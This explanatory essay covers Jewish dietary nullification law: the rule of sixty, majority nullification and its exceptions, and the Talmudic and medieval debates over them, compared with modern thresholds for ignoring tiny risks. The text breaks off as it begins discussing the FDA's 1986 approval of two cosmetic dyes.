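# Nullification in Jewish dietary law (bittul be-rov and bittul be-shishim) compared with rules for ignoring tiny risks

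## Forbidden fat in a pot of meat: the rule of sixty

Under the Jewish dietary rule of nullification (*bittul* in Hebrew), a forbidden food loses its legal effect once enough permitted food surrounds it. In the best-known form of the rule, the permitted food must be at least sixty times the volume of the forbidden food. Regulators and philosophers have proposed similar rules for risk, which treat a small enough chance of harm as zero. Any such rule needs a threshold, and the Jewish sources contain a long argument about where one threshold came from and what it measures.

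The rabbis worked out the rule by considering kitchen accidents. In one, an olive-bulk of forbidden fat falls into a pot of kosher meat, and someone must decide whether the household can still eat the meat. The fat is *helev*, hard fat such as that around the kidneys, which the Torah (the first five books of the Bible) forbids even in a kosher animal. An olive-bulk is the standard minimum amount of a forbidden food that a person must eat to incur the Torah's full penalty.

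The decision is a matter of halakha, Jewish religious law as rabbis have derived it from the Torah, the Talmud and later codes. The Talmud is a collection of rabbinic discussions completed around the fifth to sixth centuries. References here are to the Babylonian Talmud by tractate and folio, so the story of the pot is at Hullin 98a, in the tractate on slaughter and meat. Halakha has two tiers, Torah law and the rabbis' own additions. When the facts are in doubt, rabbis rule strictly on Torah law and leniently on rabbinic law.

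Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, has the story with an English translation. The pot's walls had absorbed some of the meat's juices, and the rabbi in charge (Rav Asi in one line of the text, Rav Ashi in the next) considered counting that lost volume as part of the permitted food. His colleagues objected, asking whether the pot had absorbed only the permitted meat and none of the forbidden fat. Their objection became part of later law. *Semicha-Taaruvos-Chapter 99*, a modern study guide for rabbinical students, gives the example of 2,500 grams of stew that cooks down to 1,700 before 40 grams of forbidden food fall in. The original amount would have passed, at 62.5 to one, but the ratio is now 42.5 to one, so nobody may eat the stew.

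### Taste before numbers

Everyone in that story assumed there was a ratio to meet. The ratio rests on an older principle, *ta'am ke-ikar*, under which the taste of a forbidden food counts as the food itself. A cook who removes the lump of fat whole still has a problem if the gravy tastes of it.

The obvious check is to taste the gravy, but a Jew who does so risks eating forbidden food. The rabbis therefore turned to non-Jews, whom the prohibition does not bind. Tzvee (2011), in *Talmud Bavli Hullin 97a-b*, translates a case in which a small non-kosher fish had cooked in a pot of stew, and Rabbi Yohanan told the questioners to give it to a non-Jewish cook to taste. Medieval commentators asked why they should believe the cook. According to *Permitting a Questionable Mixture*, a lesson from the Israeli seminary Yeshivat Har Etzion, the Tosafot (glosses from the schools of medieval France and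 Germany) answer that a professional would not risk his reputation by giving a false report. Others accepted the word of any non-Jew who did not know that his answer would decide whether Jews could eat the food.

Tasting doesn't work if no cook is available or if the two foods taste alike, as when forbidden kidney fat melts into permitted tail fat. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, ruled that a cook tastes the mixture when a forbidden food has fallen into a different kind of food. When tasting can't settle the matter, there must be sixty times as much permitted food as forbidden food.

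Before they had a number, the rabbis used comparisons. The Mishnah, the law collection of about 200 CE on which the Talmud comments, discusses a thigh cooked with its sciatic sinew, which the Torah forbids. Both taste of meat, so the judge imagines the sinew as meat and the thigh as turnip, and asks whether that much meat would flavour that much turnip. Linzer, a modern teacher, points out in *Torah from Our Beit Midrash*, an essay on these passages, that turnip probably takes on the taste of meat easily, so the comparison errs on the strict side. Under a later proposal, the judge imagines only the forbidden food as something else, an onion or a leek. Rabbi Abba asked why not pepper, which people can taste at one part in a thousand. Abaye replied that the sages had measured, and had found no forbidden food stronger than onion or leek. His reply is an empirical claim, though the passage gives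 no details of any trials.

### Forty-seven, forty-five, sixty-one eggs

The numbers appear on the next folio, and the first of them are hard to interpret. Two sons of Judah haNasi, the editor of the Mishnah, each rule on a mixture that a man brings to them. In Sefaria's translation, one son reports that his father permitted a mixture at 47 parts to one, and he himself permits this one at 45. The other son goes from 45 to 43, so the threshold appears to be falling.

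The Hebrew is much terser. The first son literally says, "Father did not measure at forty-seven, and I will measure at forty-five." The Talmud has no question marks, and adding one turns the sentence into a refusal: if my father would not accept forty-seven, should I accept forty-five? The permissive reading requires adding several words that aren't in the Hebrew, including "permitted." The refusal also fits the next story, in which Rabbi Hiyya sends a man away by asking whether he has even thirty parts. Linzer lists all these figures as ones that rabbis used or considered on the way to sixty, but if the sons were refusing, nobody in these stories accepted anything lower than sixty.

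According to the tradition, a non-kosher egg among sixty forbids them all, but one among sixty-one does not. Two leading rabbis of the time left open whether the sixty-one includes the non-kosher egg, and Rav Huna later required sixty-one kosher eggs besides it. For forbidden foods in general, the figure came from bar Kappara. One student taught in his name that it was sixty and another that it was a hundred, and sixty became the accepted figure. Rabbis now require sixty permitted parts to one forbidden part, so the forbidden food can be at most 1/61 of the mixture, or about 1.6 per cent.

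### The nazirite's ram

Both of bar Kappara's figures come from one verse, Numbers 6:19. A nazirite, who has vowed to abstain from wine for a time, ends the vow with sacrifices that include a ram. In the verse, the priest takes the ram's cooked foreleg, which only priests may eat. The nazirite, who need not be a priest, eats the rest. If the two cook together, flavour from the foreleg passes into meat that a layman then eats, and the Torah allows this. So at the proportion of foreleg to ram, the flavour must no longer matter.

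In Sefaria's text of the next passage, the two figures come from measuring the same animal in two ways. The ram is sixty times the foreleg if meat and bone are both counted, and a hundred times if only meat is counted. Both can be true only if the foreleg has about 40 per cent less meat for its size than the rest of the ram. That would be plausible for a bony joint, but nothing in the passage suggests that anyone measured one.

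The Talmud's editors saw that the derivation was weak. In one version of the debate, only Rabbi Shimon ben Yohai thought that the foreleg was cooked in the same pot as the ram. An early teaching also said of the ram that "this is" a permission within a prohibition, which seemed to exclude every other food. Abaye said the phrase was included because of Rabbi Yehuda, who held that a food never nullifies its own kind, and that it showed the ram was an exception even for him. But the rabbis call such an exception a novelty, and they do not generalise from novelties, which raises the question of why they would generalise sixty or a hundred from this one.

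The editors answer that the rabbis learned a stringency from the ram, because by Torah law a simple majority of permitted food would have been enough. The verse was too peculiar to support a new permission, but the rabbis were willing to take a precaution from it. In this passage the rule of sixty tightens the default, under which permitted food nullifies forbidden food merely by outnumbering it (majority nullification, which has its own rules). It raises the required ratio from anything over one to one up to sixty to one, though an outsider will probably take it for a leniency that overlooks forbidden food when it is only about 1.6 per cent of the mixture.

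The fourteenth-century commentator known as the Ran went further and called the whole derivation a mere scriptural support, a verse attached to a rule that has some other basis. His remark appears in Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century commentary, on Sefaria as *Beit Yosef, Yoreh De'ah 98.7*. Tosafot also treated the ram as a support and traced the number sixty to received tradition, according to *When It's Null and Void* (2011) from the kosher certification agency Star-K.

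Abaye argued against a hundred by citing a ruling about lentils, which brought taste back into a discussion that had been about a verse. In Sefaria's text of the continuation, he cites a Mishnah on split beans from the priests' share of the harvest, cooked with ordinary lentils. If the beans give no flavour, anyone may eat the dish, even if the lentils are less than a hundred and one times the amount of beans. Some smaller amount must therefore be enough, and Abaye took it to be sixty.

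### What sixty measures

The Talmud gives two accounts of the number sixty. On folio 97, it is the test when no cook is available to taste the food. On folio 98, it is derived from the proportions of a ram. Linzer suspects that the two accounts began as the views of rival schools, one concerned with flavour and the other with quantity. Medieval commentators had to combine them into a single law, and did so in at least four ways.

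For Tosafot, whether the food is permitted depends on whether the forbidden fat can be tasted. At sixty parts permitted food to one part fat, it is safe to assume that it can't, so no tasting is needed. A pot at forty to one can still be permitted if a cook tastes it and detects no fat.

Rashi, the eleventh-century author of the standard commentary, held that a cook's word helps only if the pot already has sixty parts. Sefaria's *Beit Yosef, Yoreh De'ah 98.3* records two good objections. The Ran argued that "we rely on a cook" implies leniency, yet on Rashi's reading the cook could only forbid the pot, since one with sixty parts would be permitted without him. The Rosh, a German-born authority who settled in Spain, added that Rava seems to bring in sixty only for cases where taste can't settle the matter.

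Rashi's position is easier to understand given his general view of taste. According to Sefaria's *HaAgur, Laws of Kechal 1264*, a fifteenth-century digest, he thought that only rabbinic law treats taste as substance. If so, quantity comes first and taste second. His grandson Rabbenu Tam held that the principle is Torah law, and practice followed Rabbenu Tam. Yeshivat Har Etzion cites a milder explanation from a later work, the *Minchat Kohen*. It holds that Rashi cared about taste as much as anyone but distrusted a cook who reported something improbable, such as no taste of fat at forty to one.

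Nahmanides, in thirteenth-century Spain, distinguished two cases. If a forbidden piece came out of the pot and left only juice or flavour behind, the cook can declare the pot permitted at any ratio. If the piece dissolved, the forbidden food itself is still there, and only sixty parts can nullify it. It is uncertain what he would say about a piece that partly melted, and Sefaria's *Prisha, Yoreh De'ah 98.9*, a commentary from around 1600, offers more than one possible answer.

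Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, used the rule of sixty as a fallback for mixtures that can't be judged by taste. His example in the *Mishneh Torah* is kidney fat that melts into beans. Someone tastes the beans, and if they do not taste of fat, they are permitted. Where tasting is impossible because both foods are of one kind, rabbinic law forbids the mixture until the forbidden part disappears "because of the tiny proportion" it makes up. The required ratio of permitted to forbidden food is sixty to one for most foods, a hundred to one for the priests' share, and two hundred to one for fruit from a tree's first three years. The flavour of such fruit presumably doesn't carry more than three times as far as the flavour of fat, so on this account the ratios can hardly be measurements of taste, and instead set how small the forbidden part must be before the law ignores it.

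In Maimonides' code, the rabbis alone forbid taste without substance. Torah law applies when the fat is so concentrated that every portion the size of three eggs contains an olive-bulk of it. Linzer describes Maimonides as treating taste as a matter of Torah law, which is broader than the code's rule.

The theories lead to different rulings in practice. If a pot holds forty parts meat to one part melted forbidden fat, and a cook tastes the food and detects no fat, Tosafot and Maimonides permit it, while Rashi and Nahmanides forbid it. If the ratio is seventy to one and a cook is available, Tosafot permits eating the food without a tasting, while Rashi and Maimonides would have the cook taste it first.

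Karo's code, the *Shulchan Arukh*, follows Maimonides in having a non-Jew taste the food and using the rule of sixty if there is nobody to ask. Moses Isserles, known as the Rema, whose glosses adapt the code to Ashkenazic (central and eastern European) practice, wrote that people no longer rely on such tasting and always use the rule of sixty. One later authority explained that by then everybody knew why a Jew would ask them to taste soup, so no taster could be unaware of what depended on the answer. *Semicha-Taaruvos-Chapter 98* reports that another authority, Akiva Eiger, admitted he did not know the proper reason. The guide also says that Sephardic Jews, who generally follow Karo, use the rule of sixty today, though Star-K says they still use a taster under certain conditions.

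The Rema's change made the rule less accurate, because a pot at fifty to one is now forbidden even if no one could taste the fat. But any two people with a measuring jug will agree on the result. Linzer observes that the Rema began from Tosafot's theory, in which the number is only evidence about taste, and ended with a practice closest to Rashi's, in which the number is a requirement.

If a pot spills after the forbidden piece has been removed but before anyone has measured the contents, the ruling depends on whether the doubt concerns rabbinic or Torah law. If forbidden fat fell into permitted fat, and the permitted fat was certainly the larger part, what remains may be eaten, because the only doubt is whether the mixture met the rabbis' requirement of sixty parts to one. If forbidden meat fell into soup, what remains is forbidden, because a foreign taste is a matter of Torah law, where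 doubt is resolved strictly.

### Strong flavours

If sixty parts are meant to ensure that the taste is gone, the rule should fail for foods with a very strong taste, and the Rema makes that exception. In Sefaria's translation of Yoreh De'ah 98:8 (the part of the *Shulchan Arukh* that covers food), a food that is itself forbidden is not nullified even in a thousand parts as long as people can taste it. Its examples are salt and spices.

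Some modern flavourings work at far lower concentrations than one part in sixty. Star-K mentions civet absolute, an extract from the secretions of a cat-like animal, which manufacturers add at parts per million to the flavours in drinks, ice cream and sweets. The rule of sixty treats a forbidden ingredient as tasteless at 1/61 of the mixture, or roughly 16,400 parts per million. An ingredient that adds flavour at one part per million is therefore active at a dilution about 16,000 times greater. Star-K still considers a product kosher if such a flavouring gets in by accident at one part per billion, where nobody can detect it, so the test here is taste rather than a fixed ratio.

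The dilution at which a flavour vanishes depends on the flavour, so sixty can be a safe proxy only for ordinary foods such as meat and fat, which Abaye said were no stronger than an onion. If someone does taste ordinary fat at seventy to one, Karo held that the pot is forbidden, because the proxy has failed. The nineteenth-century *Arukh HaShulchan* permits it, because the Torah never forbade a taste so weakened, and explains that spices differ because their taste keeps its strength past sixty. On that view, sixty is the threshold for which tastes count in law rather than evidence of whether a taste remains.

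### Half a piece, and a second piece

If an olive-bulk is 25 ml, a round figure, the pot needs 1,500 ml of permitted food. Both are measured by volume, and a cook can find the volume of the piece by lowering it into a vessel full to the brim and catching the overflow. The whole piece counts, even if it comes out of the stew looking untouched. The rabbis at Hullin 97b considered counting only what had seeped out of it, but rejected this because nobody could know how much that was. The *Shulchan Arukh* gives the same rule and reason in the passage that Sefaria's *Forbidden and permitted mixtures* translates.

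A smaller piece of fat needs proportionally less meat, but the ratio stays the same. In a second story in Hullin 98a, half an olive-bulk of fat falls into a pot, and Mar bar Rav Ashi considers requiring only thirty times as much meat. He seems to have reasoned that half the punishable amount needed only half the ratio. In round figures, he would have let 375 ml of meat nullify 12.5 ml of fat. His father, Rav Ashi, told him not to make light of the rabbis' measures, and added that according to Rabbi Yohanan even half the punishable amount is forbidden by Torah law. The fat therefore needed the full sixty parts, or 750 ml. The rule has no minimum amount, so even a crumb of fat can make the meat forbidden if there is less than sixty times as much meat.

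The first pot contains 25 ml of fat in exactly 1,500 ml of meat, so the meat is permitted. Then a second 25 ml of the same fat falls in. The meat is still sixty times the volume of the new fat alone, but the two amounts of fat together make 50 ml in 1,500, or one part in thirty.

The Ra'avad, a twelfth-century Provençal authority, held that a nullified food stays nullified and does not combine with forbidden food that falls in later. He relied on a remark in the Talmud about forbidden wine dripping into a vat of permitted wine, where each drop is nullified as it lands. Nahmanides and most others held that the first piece "reawakens" (*hozer ve-ne'or*) and counts again. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Permitting Questionable Mixtures* connects this dispute to the one about what sixty measures. If sixty parts change the legal status of the fat, the change might well be permanent, but if they only indicate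 that nobody can taste it, the permission has to lapse once people can.

The Rema ruled in favor of reawakening at Yoreh De'ah 99:6. *Semicha-Taaruvos-Chapter 99* works through this case and requires 120 olive-bulks of permitted food for two of fat, or 3,000 ml here. The pot has only half that, so it is forbidden. Two forbidden foods with different tastes would not have combined, and each would have needed only sixty times its own volume.

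However, a forbidden ingredient that has been nullified can stay nullified when it moves to another pot. In another example from the guide, 10 ml of milk falls into 650 ml of water, and the water later spills into 100 grams of meat stew. The meat is far less than sixty times the milk, but the stew is kosher because the water had already nullified the milk. The spill did not make the milk more concentrated, whereas the second piece of fat doubled the amount of fat in the same meat.

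The owner of the spoiled pot may not rescue it by adding another 1,500 ml of permitted food, since halakha bans deliberate dilution. If the pot accidentally tips into a larger one, Karo still counts only the 50 ml of fat as forbidden, so 3,000 ml of permitted food is enough, including the meat from the first pot. The Rema treats food that has absorbed a forbidden taste as forbidden in its own right, as Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Estimating the Shiur of Shishim* explains, with some leniency for liquids when the financial loss would be serious. Under his rule, the larger pot must contain 93 litres of permitted food, sixty times the full 1,550 ml from the first pot.

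## Three pieces of meat: nullification by majority and its exceptions

A cook has three identical pieces of raw meat, two kosher and one not, and has lost track of which is which. Because the meat is raw, no flavour has passed between the pieces, and the rule of sixty does not apply. Halakha lets the household eat the meat solely because the kosher pieces outnumber the non-kosher one.

Rabbis call this a dry mixture, because the pieces stay separate but nobody can tell them apart. YUTorah's *Nullification of Prohibited Mixtures* cites the *Pri Megadim*, an eighteenth-century commentary, for the view that three pieces in three different places still count as a mixture if nobody knows which one is forbidden.

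In Sefaria's text of Zevachim 79a, Rava applies the test of taste to mixtures of different kinds of food, majority to mixtures of the same kind, and appearance wherever someone can recognise the forbidden item. The three pieces are of one kind and look alike, so the majority test applies. Maimonides thought the rabbis required more than a bare majority here, as they did for melted fat, but Karo's *Shulchan Arukh* allows the household to rely on a two-to-one majority.

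Nullification by majority is stranger than the case of the pot, because the forbidden piece remains whole and someone will eat it. According to Yeshivat Chovevei Torah's *When Bacon Falls on the Food*, the Mishnah discusses several dry mixtures and never treats the forbidden item as nullified. The Talmud's editors assumed that a majority should have nullified it, and explained each case as an exception. The article acknowledges that the Mishnah's authors may not have accepted the rule.

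### A verse about judges

The usual source for following a majority is Exodus 23:2, a verse about courts. Louis Jacobs (1984) explains in *Rubba* that its plain sense is a warning not to follow a majority into doing evil. The rabbis read its last words as a separate instruction to follow the majority in other matters.

At Hullin 11a the rabbis ask which majorities the verse covers. It clearly covers a majority "in front of us", such as the votes of judges or nine kosher shops out of ten in a town (*Talmud Bavli Hullin 11a-b translation of Tzvee Zahavy*, 2011). It is less clear that it covers a majority that nobody can count, such as the majority of children who will grow up to be fertile. In *The Thought of Rabbi Gedaliah Nadel*, the contemporary Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham suggests that the difference mattered because the proportion of kosher shops is known, while a claim about most children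 has to be generalised from a sample.

Ten rabbis then offer proofs for the uncounted kind of majority. Most argue that the Torah requires an animal without a certain hidden defect, that nobody can check for the defect, and that the Torah must therefore be relying on most animals being sound. Rav Ashi's proof is ordinary slaughter. The knife might pass through an old hole in the animal's throat and destroy the evidence, yet the Torah lets people eat the meat. The reply is that people may rely on the majority only where checking is impossible. Even Rabbi Meir, who generally did worry about the minority of cases, must have accepted this, because otherwise he could not have eaten meat.

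All of these proofs are about finding out a fact, such as whether this animal had a hole in its throat, but with the three pieces, everyone already knows that one is forbidden.

### Probably kosher, or actually kosher

Rashba, a thirteenth-century authority in Barcelona, still seems to have treated the three pieces as a question of fact about each piece. The first piece someone picks up has a two-thirds chance of being kosher, so halakha classes it as kosher and the person may eat it. The same reasoning applies to the next piece and to the last.

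After one piece is eaten, each of the remaining two still has a one-third chance of being forbidden, not one-half, provided that nobody learned anything from eating the first. Abraham reports that Rashba forbade the last two for lack of a majority, and objects that there is no statistical reason to do so. But YUTorah and Yeshivat Chovevei Torah report that Rashba allowed them. The eighteenth-century Vilna Gaon compared the case to two people who walk down separate roads, one of which has a grave under it. If they come to a rabbi separately, he can declare each of them ritually pure, even though the two rulings can't both be true.

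The chance that the eater has had the forbidden piece does rise, from one in three after the first piece to two in three after the second and certainty after the third. Some medieval authorities seem to have taken this into account. The Tosafot Rid, an Italian commentary, says that one person who eats all three, even at different times, has sinned and owes a sin-offering. Tosafot raise the possibility that one person should not eat all three, and Rashi says to throw one away.

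The Rosh rejected this approach and held that the majority turns the forbidden piece into a permitted one, so one person can eat all three in a single sitting or cook them in one pot. The Rashba forbade both, because someone who eats all three together is certainly eating forbidden meat, and pieces cooked together absorb each other's flavour.

If two kosher pieces convert a forbidden third, as the Rosh holds, it is hard to see why a forbidden piece in a stew should ever need sixty parts, since the kosher pieces usually outnumber it before cooking. He answered that the change happens only when someone becomes aware of the mixture. YUTorah gives the example of a soup with only five times the volume of one piece. If the cook knew about the mix-up before adding the meat, the Rosh permits the soup. If the cook found out while it was simmering, the soup needs sixty parts and is forbidden. Rashba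 forbids it either way. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah asks what the Rosh would say about a woman who learned of the mix-up only after eating all three pieces, but leaves the question open.

In section 109 of Yoreh De'ah, Karo follows Rashba in ruling that nobody may eat the three pieces together and that the soup is forbidden. He also cites the view that one person should not eat them all. The Rema adopts that view and adds that the household should discard a piece or give it to a non-Jew. But when forbidding the soup would cause a loss, he relies on the Rosh and permits it. The Rema knew these rulings were inconsistent in theory, since he wrote elsewhere that the two questions must have the same answer. He seems to have thought that the Rosh was basically right, but that people should follow Rashba when doing so would cause little loss.

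It is doubtful that Rashba's rule rests on probability. If it did, he should have forbidden eating two of the pieces at once, because there is a two-thirds chance that one of them is forbidden. The Shach, a seventeenth-century commentary on the code, offers proof that he allowed eating two at once, and Yeshivat Chovevei Torah adds that Rashba says so explicitly in one of his works. On this reading, he agreed with the Rosh that the piece has lost its forbidden status, and the ban on eating all three together is a rabbinic precaution against knowingly tasting forbidden meat. Karo's own commentary, the *Arukh HaShulchan* and apparently the Vilna Gaon nevertheless took Rashba to be relying on probability, which is hard to reconcile with his allowing two at once.

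### What the owner would lose

If the forbidden piece is still forbidden meat in some sense, the permission to eat it needs another justification. Abraham, in *Probability and Statistics*, suggests that the permission protects people's property. If one kosher piece is mixed with one forbidden piece and the law forbids both, the owner loses one permitted piece to avoid eating one forbidden piece. Abraham treats this as an even trade, which Torah law requires. With two kosher pieces, the owner would lose two to avoid eating one, so in Abraham's view Torah law permits the meat out of pity for the owner.

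Abraham calls this an expected-value consideration, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. But if the household eats all three pieces, the outcome is certain, so he is really just comparing two bad outcomes.

The evidence comes from food that will become permitted later. If the lost piece is forbidden only until tomorrow night, the rabbis do not let even a majority of a thousand to one nullify it, and the household has to wait. Rashi's reason is that nobody should rely on nullification when they can soon eat the same food with no question about it. Abraham infers that nullification must leave some reservation about eating the food, since otherwise there would be no point in waiting. His theory also explains the exception, because an owner who can wait loses nothing by waiting.

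Halakha expects people to give up all their money rather than break a prohibition, so one could object that the loss of two pieces of meat shouldn't count. Abraham replies that the mixed-up piece no longer carries the ordinary prohibition. Only a reason to avoid it remains, perhaps that forbidden food is thought to dull the soul, though he doubts this. His reply weakens the theory somewhat, because the property argument now has to outweigh only the remaining reason, and nothing in the sources sets that reason's value at exactly one piece of kosher meat.

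The Ran explained the rule about waiting differently. In the translation at Dafyomi.co.il, he starts from Rabbi Yehuda's view that a food never nullifies its own kind, because similar things strengthen each other. The other sages held that kosher and non-kosher meat are different enough, since one is permitted and the other isn't. But food that will be permitted tomorrow is already partly like the permitted food around it. If it is also the same kind of food, the two are too similar for one to nullify the other.

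On this account, Abraham's inference fails. The food stays forbidden because nullification never happened, so the case can't show how fully nullification permits food when it does happen. Abraham accepts this but says most medieval authorities sided with Rashi. The Ran's theory has one clear advantage. It explains why, on the view he defends, such food can be nullified in a different kind of food, whereas Rashi's advice to wait would seem to apply to any mixture.

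It has a weakness too, because it doesn't explain why the rabbis also told people to wait when they merely doubted whether a food was forbidden by rabbinic law. A single doubtful egg is not a mixture. Dafyomi.co.il's *"Davar She'yesh Lo Matirin" and "Min B'Mino"* credits this objection to Akiva Eiger. One later answer is that the Ran accepted Rashi's reason for doubts but not for mixtures, because food that a majority has nullified is already permitted and there is nothing to wait for. Abraham disputes this last point.

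Yechezkel Landau, the eighteenth-century rabbi of Prague, found a case where the two explanations can lead to different rulings. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Yesh Lo Matirin (II)*, he considered reusable objects that people may not handle on the Sabbath. Someone who waits to use a tool permanently loses a day's use of it, whereas meat can still be eaten later. Rashi's reason might therefore not apply to the tool, while the Ran's would.

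### Nine shops and one

The rules for doubtful facts also use the term "majority", but they apply to a different situation. In the standard case, a town has nine kosher butchers and one non-kosher butcher. A piece of meat found in the street is permitted because it probably came from a kosher shop. Unlike in nullification, nobody knows whether any forbidden meat is present.

If someone bought the meat in one of the ten shops and forgot which, it is forbidden. The rule is that anything "fixed" in its place counts as an even doubt, so nine to one becomes one to one. (Everyone knows which shop is the non-kosher one, whereas nobody can point to the forbidden piece among the three, and this is the usual reason for not applying the "fixed" rule to them.)

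Mathematically, the chance that the meat is not kosher is one in ten whether it was found in the street or bought in a shop. Rabinovitch (1969), in *Probability in the Talmud*, suggests that once the meat was bought in a particular shop, the other nine are irrelevant, which leaves two possibilities, kosher or not. But two possibilities need not be equally likely. Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate in economics, offered a better reason in a lecture, Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Kavu'a and Parush* (2016). The buyer chose the shop, wants to eat the meat, and is also the one who says he forgot. Economists call this moral hazard, and it means the ordinary odds no longer apply.

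Aumann's explanation fits the butcher well but fits one of his other examples less well. Someone touches one of ten dead animals, nine of which make a person ritually impure and one of which, a frog, does not. The "fixed" rule treats the nine-in-ten chance of impurity as an even doubt. In a public place, Jewish law resolves such a doubt leniently, so the rule benefits the interested party.

Even Rabbi Meir ignored a minority of a minority. Rabinovitch cites a discussion of cheese made with rennet from the stomachs of calves, some of which might have been slaughtered for idol worship. Such calves were a minority of calves, and calves were a minority of cattle. This resembles a rule for ignoring small risks, but it sets no numerical threshold, and a minority of a minority can be almost a quarter of the whole.

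### When a life is at stake

Samuel, a third-century Babylonian rabbi, said that the sages did not follow the majority in saving a life. In the example at Yoma 84b, a building collapses on the Sabbath onto one member of a group, and the rescuers don't know which one. The Talmud's rule permits people to break the Sabbath to dig out a Jew. According to Dafyomi.co.il's *Do We Follow the Majority Regarding Piku'ach Nefesh*, Samuel can't have meant a mostly Jewish group, since following the majority would already require a rescue, or an evenly divided one, since an even doubt about life is resolved in favour of rescue. He must have meant a group of nine non-Jews and one Jew, so a one-in-ten chance that the person is Jewish is enough to justify a rescue.

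On the next page, in the text at Hadran's *Yoma 85*, Samuel applies this to an abandoned baby. In a mostly non-Jewish town the baby counts as non-Jewish for other purposes, but he says this does not apply to saving its life.

Karo's code limits the rule in an odd way, by giving different rulings in two cases with the same odds. The Hebrew text in Sefaria's *Acceptable Risk* describes ten people in a courtyard, one of them Jewish, so the chance that any one person is Jewish is one in ten. If one person walks into another courtyard and a building collapses on him, rescuers dig, because the rest of the group stayed "fixed" and the doubt is treated as even. If all ten were leaving and one turned off into the other courtyard before the collapse, rescuers do not dig, because he probably came from the majority.

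The rabbis did tolerate some danger to life. They thought the influence of Mars made bloodletting dangerous on certain days, including Fridays. But people commonly did it on Fridays, and the rabbis let them, citing the verse "The Lord protects the simple-hearted." A modern discussion in the same Sefaria collection applies the principle to risks that society accepts as reasonable. The threshold here is what people usually do rather than a ratio.

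### Rings, pomegranates and guests

Some forbidden things are never nullified. Objects used in idol worship are an example, because the prohibition is so grave. Talmudology's *Zevachim 74a ~ Talmudic Probability Theory II* quotes the ruling in Karo's code that one such object among a thousand makes them all forbidden.

The phrase "one in ten thousand" comes from the Mishnah's discussion of sacrificial animals that have become mixed up with a forbidden one. In Sefaria's text of Zevachim 74a, Rava quotes it to challenge a lenient ruling about an idol's ring. The ring was lost among a hundred others, and then one of the rings fell into the sea. Rav permitted the rest, assuming that the forbidden ring was the one that sank. When questioned, Rav Nahman said Rav meant that people could sell the rings only in pairs, so that at least one of each pair was certainly permitted.

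Rav also ruled on a hundred rings that had separated into groups of forty and sixty. If the forty then mix with other rings, those others remain permitted, because the idol's ring is probably among the sixty. If the sixty mix with other rings, those others become forbidden.

Rabinovitch wondered why the example was forty and sixty when forty-nine and fifty-one would have made the point more sharply. He imagined adding one new ring to each group and calculated the chance of drawing the idol's ring from each. The chance is 40/100 × 1/41, about 0.976 per cent, for the group of forty, and 60/100 × 1/61, about 0.984 per cent, for the group of sixty. The second chance is larger by about one part in 122. He multiplied this relative difference by the original chance of one in a hundred, got 1 in 12,200, and compared it with the Mishnah's one in ten thousand, which he treated as the smallest probability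 that still counted. A split of 39 and 61 gives 1 in 10,991, which is still below that threshold, while a split of 38 and 62 gives 1 in 9,975, which is just above it.

He presented this as an attempt to reconstruct "a plausible line of Talmudic reasoning", and acknowledged that the text contains no computations. The conjecture is ingenious but probably wrong. The first figure to pass one in ten thousand is 39, and he has to argue for taking the next number up to reach forty. More seriously, in the Mishnah *even* one in ten thousand forbids the whole group, which seems to rule out any threshold. Forty and sixty are also round numbers, so they may not have been calculated at all.

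Other items are not nullified because they are important. Rabbi Meir included anything that people usually count, while his colleagues limited the list to six items and Rabbi Akiva to seven. Maimonides' list, in the translation *Forbidden Mixtures*, has seven, including pomegranates from Badan, sealed barrels and cabbage heads. He extended it to anything that people of a given time and place consider important, and said that all these exceptions are rabbinic.

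In a teaching on the same page as the rings, Rabbi Yehuda considers a case where one forbidden pomegranate falls into ten thousand others, and one fruit from that group then falls into another ten thousand. He forbids them all. The chance that any given fruit in the last group is the forbidden one is about one in a hundred million, so his ruling can't have depended on how likely anyone was to eat it. Rabbi Shimon was more lenient about such double doubts.

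The exception for important things can also apply to the three pieces of meat. If the forbidden piece is good enough to serve to guests, no number of kosher pieces nullifies it. But once someone minces all the meat together, the forbidden part is no longer a piece that anyone would serve, and Maimonides permits the mixture at sixty to one. The exception is awkward for Abraham's theory, because the owner of three fine cuts gets less help than the owner of three scraps, despite having more to lose. Abraham could answer that he was explaining Torah law, and that the rabbis added this exception later.

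Yechiel Michel Epstein's *Arukh HaShulchan* sorts the exceptions by reason at the start of *Yoreh De'ah › Siman 100*. Whole creatures, counted items and pieces fit for guests are exceptions because they are important, leavening and seasoning because they strongly affect flavour, and food that will become permitted because people can wait to eat it. According to All Daf's *When Is a Neder Davar She'yesh Lo Matirim*, Maimonides put leaven on Passover in this last group because people may eat it after the festival. The page adds that a mixture containing a little leaven need not be burned, because the duty to get rid of leaven, unlike the ban on eating it, will not lapse.

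### Adding a piece on purpose

Suppose the cook has only two pieces, one kosher and one not, and can't tell them apart. A third piece, known to be kosher, is in the larder. Adding it would create a kosher majority, but halakha forbids the cook to add it.

Most medieval authorities considered the ban on intentional nullification rabbinic, though the Ra'avad derived it from the nazirite's ram. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Intentional Nullification of Prohibited Substances* suggests that people might miscalculate the amount they need, that it may be wrong to eat forbidden food deliberately even in a mixture, or that nullification may exist only to deal with accidents. Rashba allowed people to keep using a very large pot that had absorbed a little forbidden food, if they only ever cooked large quantities in it. His ruling fits the worry about miscalculation, since they could hardly get the amounts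 wrong.

Landau thought the ban was stricter for dry mixtures, where he considered it Torah law. He argued that if the prophet Elijah came and pointed out the forbidden piece, it would still be forbidden, so the Torah can't have meant people to create such mixtures on purpose. The argument is harder to make on the Rosh's view that the piece has really become kosher.

Someone who breaks the ban may not eat the result, and Karo's code also forbids it to anyone for whose sake it was done. Later authorities disagreed about a baker who adds a trace of something non-kosher to bread. The Taz, a seventeenth-century commentary, forbids the bread to the baker's family but lets customers eat it, while Akiva Eiger forbids it to customers as well.

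## Two cosmetic dyes: the one-in-a-million threshold in American law

American cosmetics manufacturers, who deliberately add small amounts of dye to their products, are roughly like the baker who adds a trace of something non-kosher. On August 7, 1986, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for use in external cosmetics. Both had caused cancer in laboratory animals, but the FDA approved them because it thought the danger to people was too small to matter.

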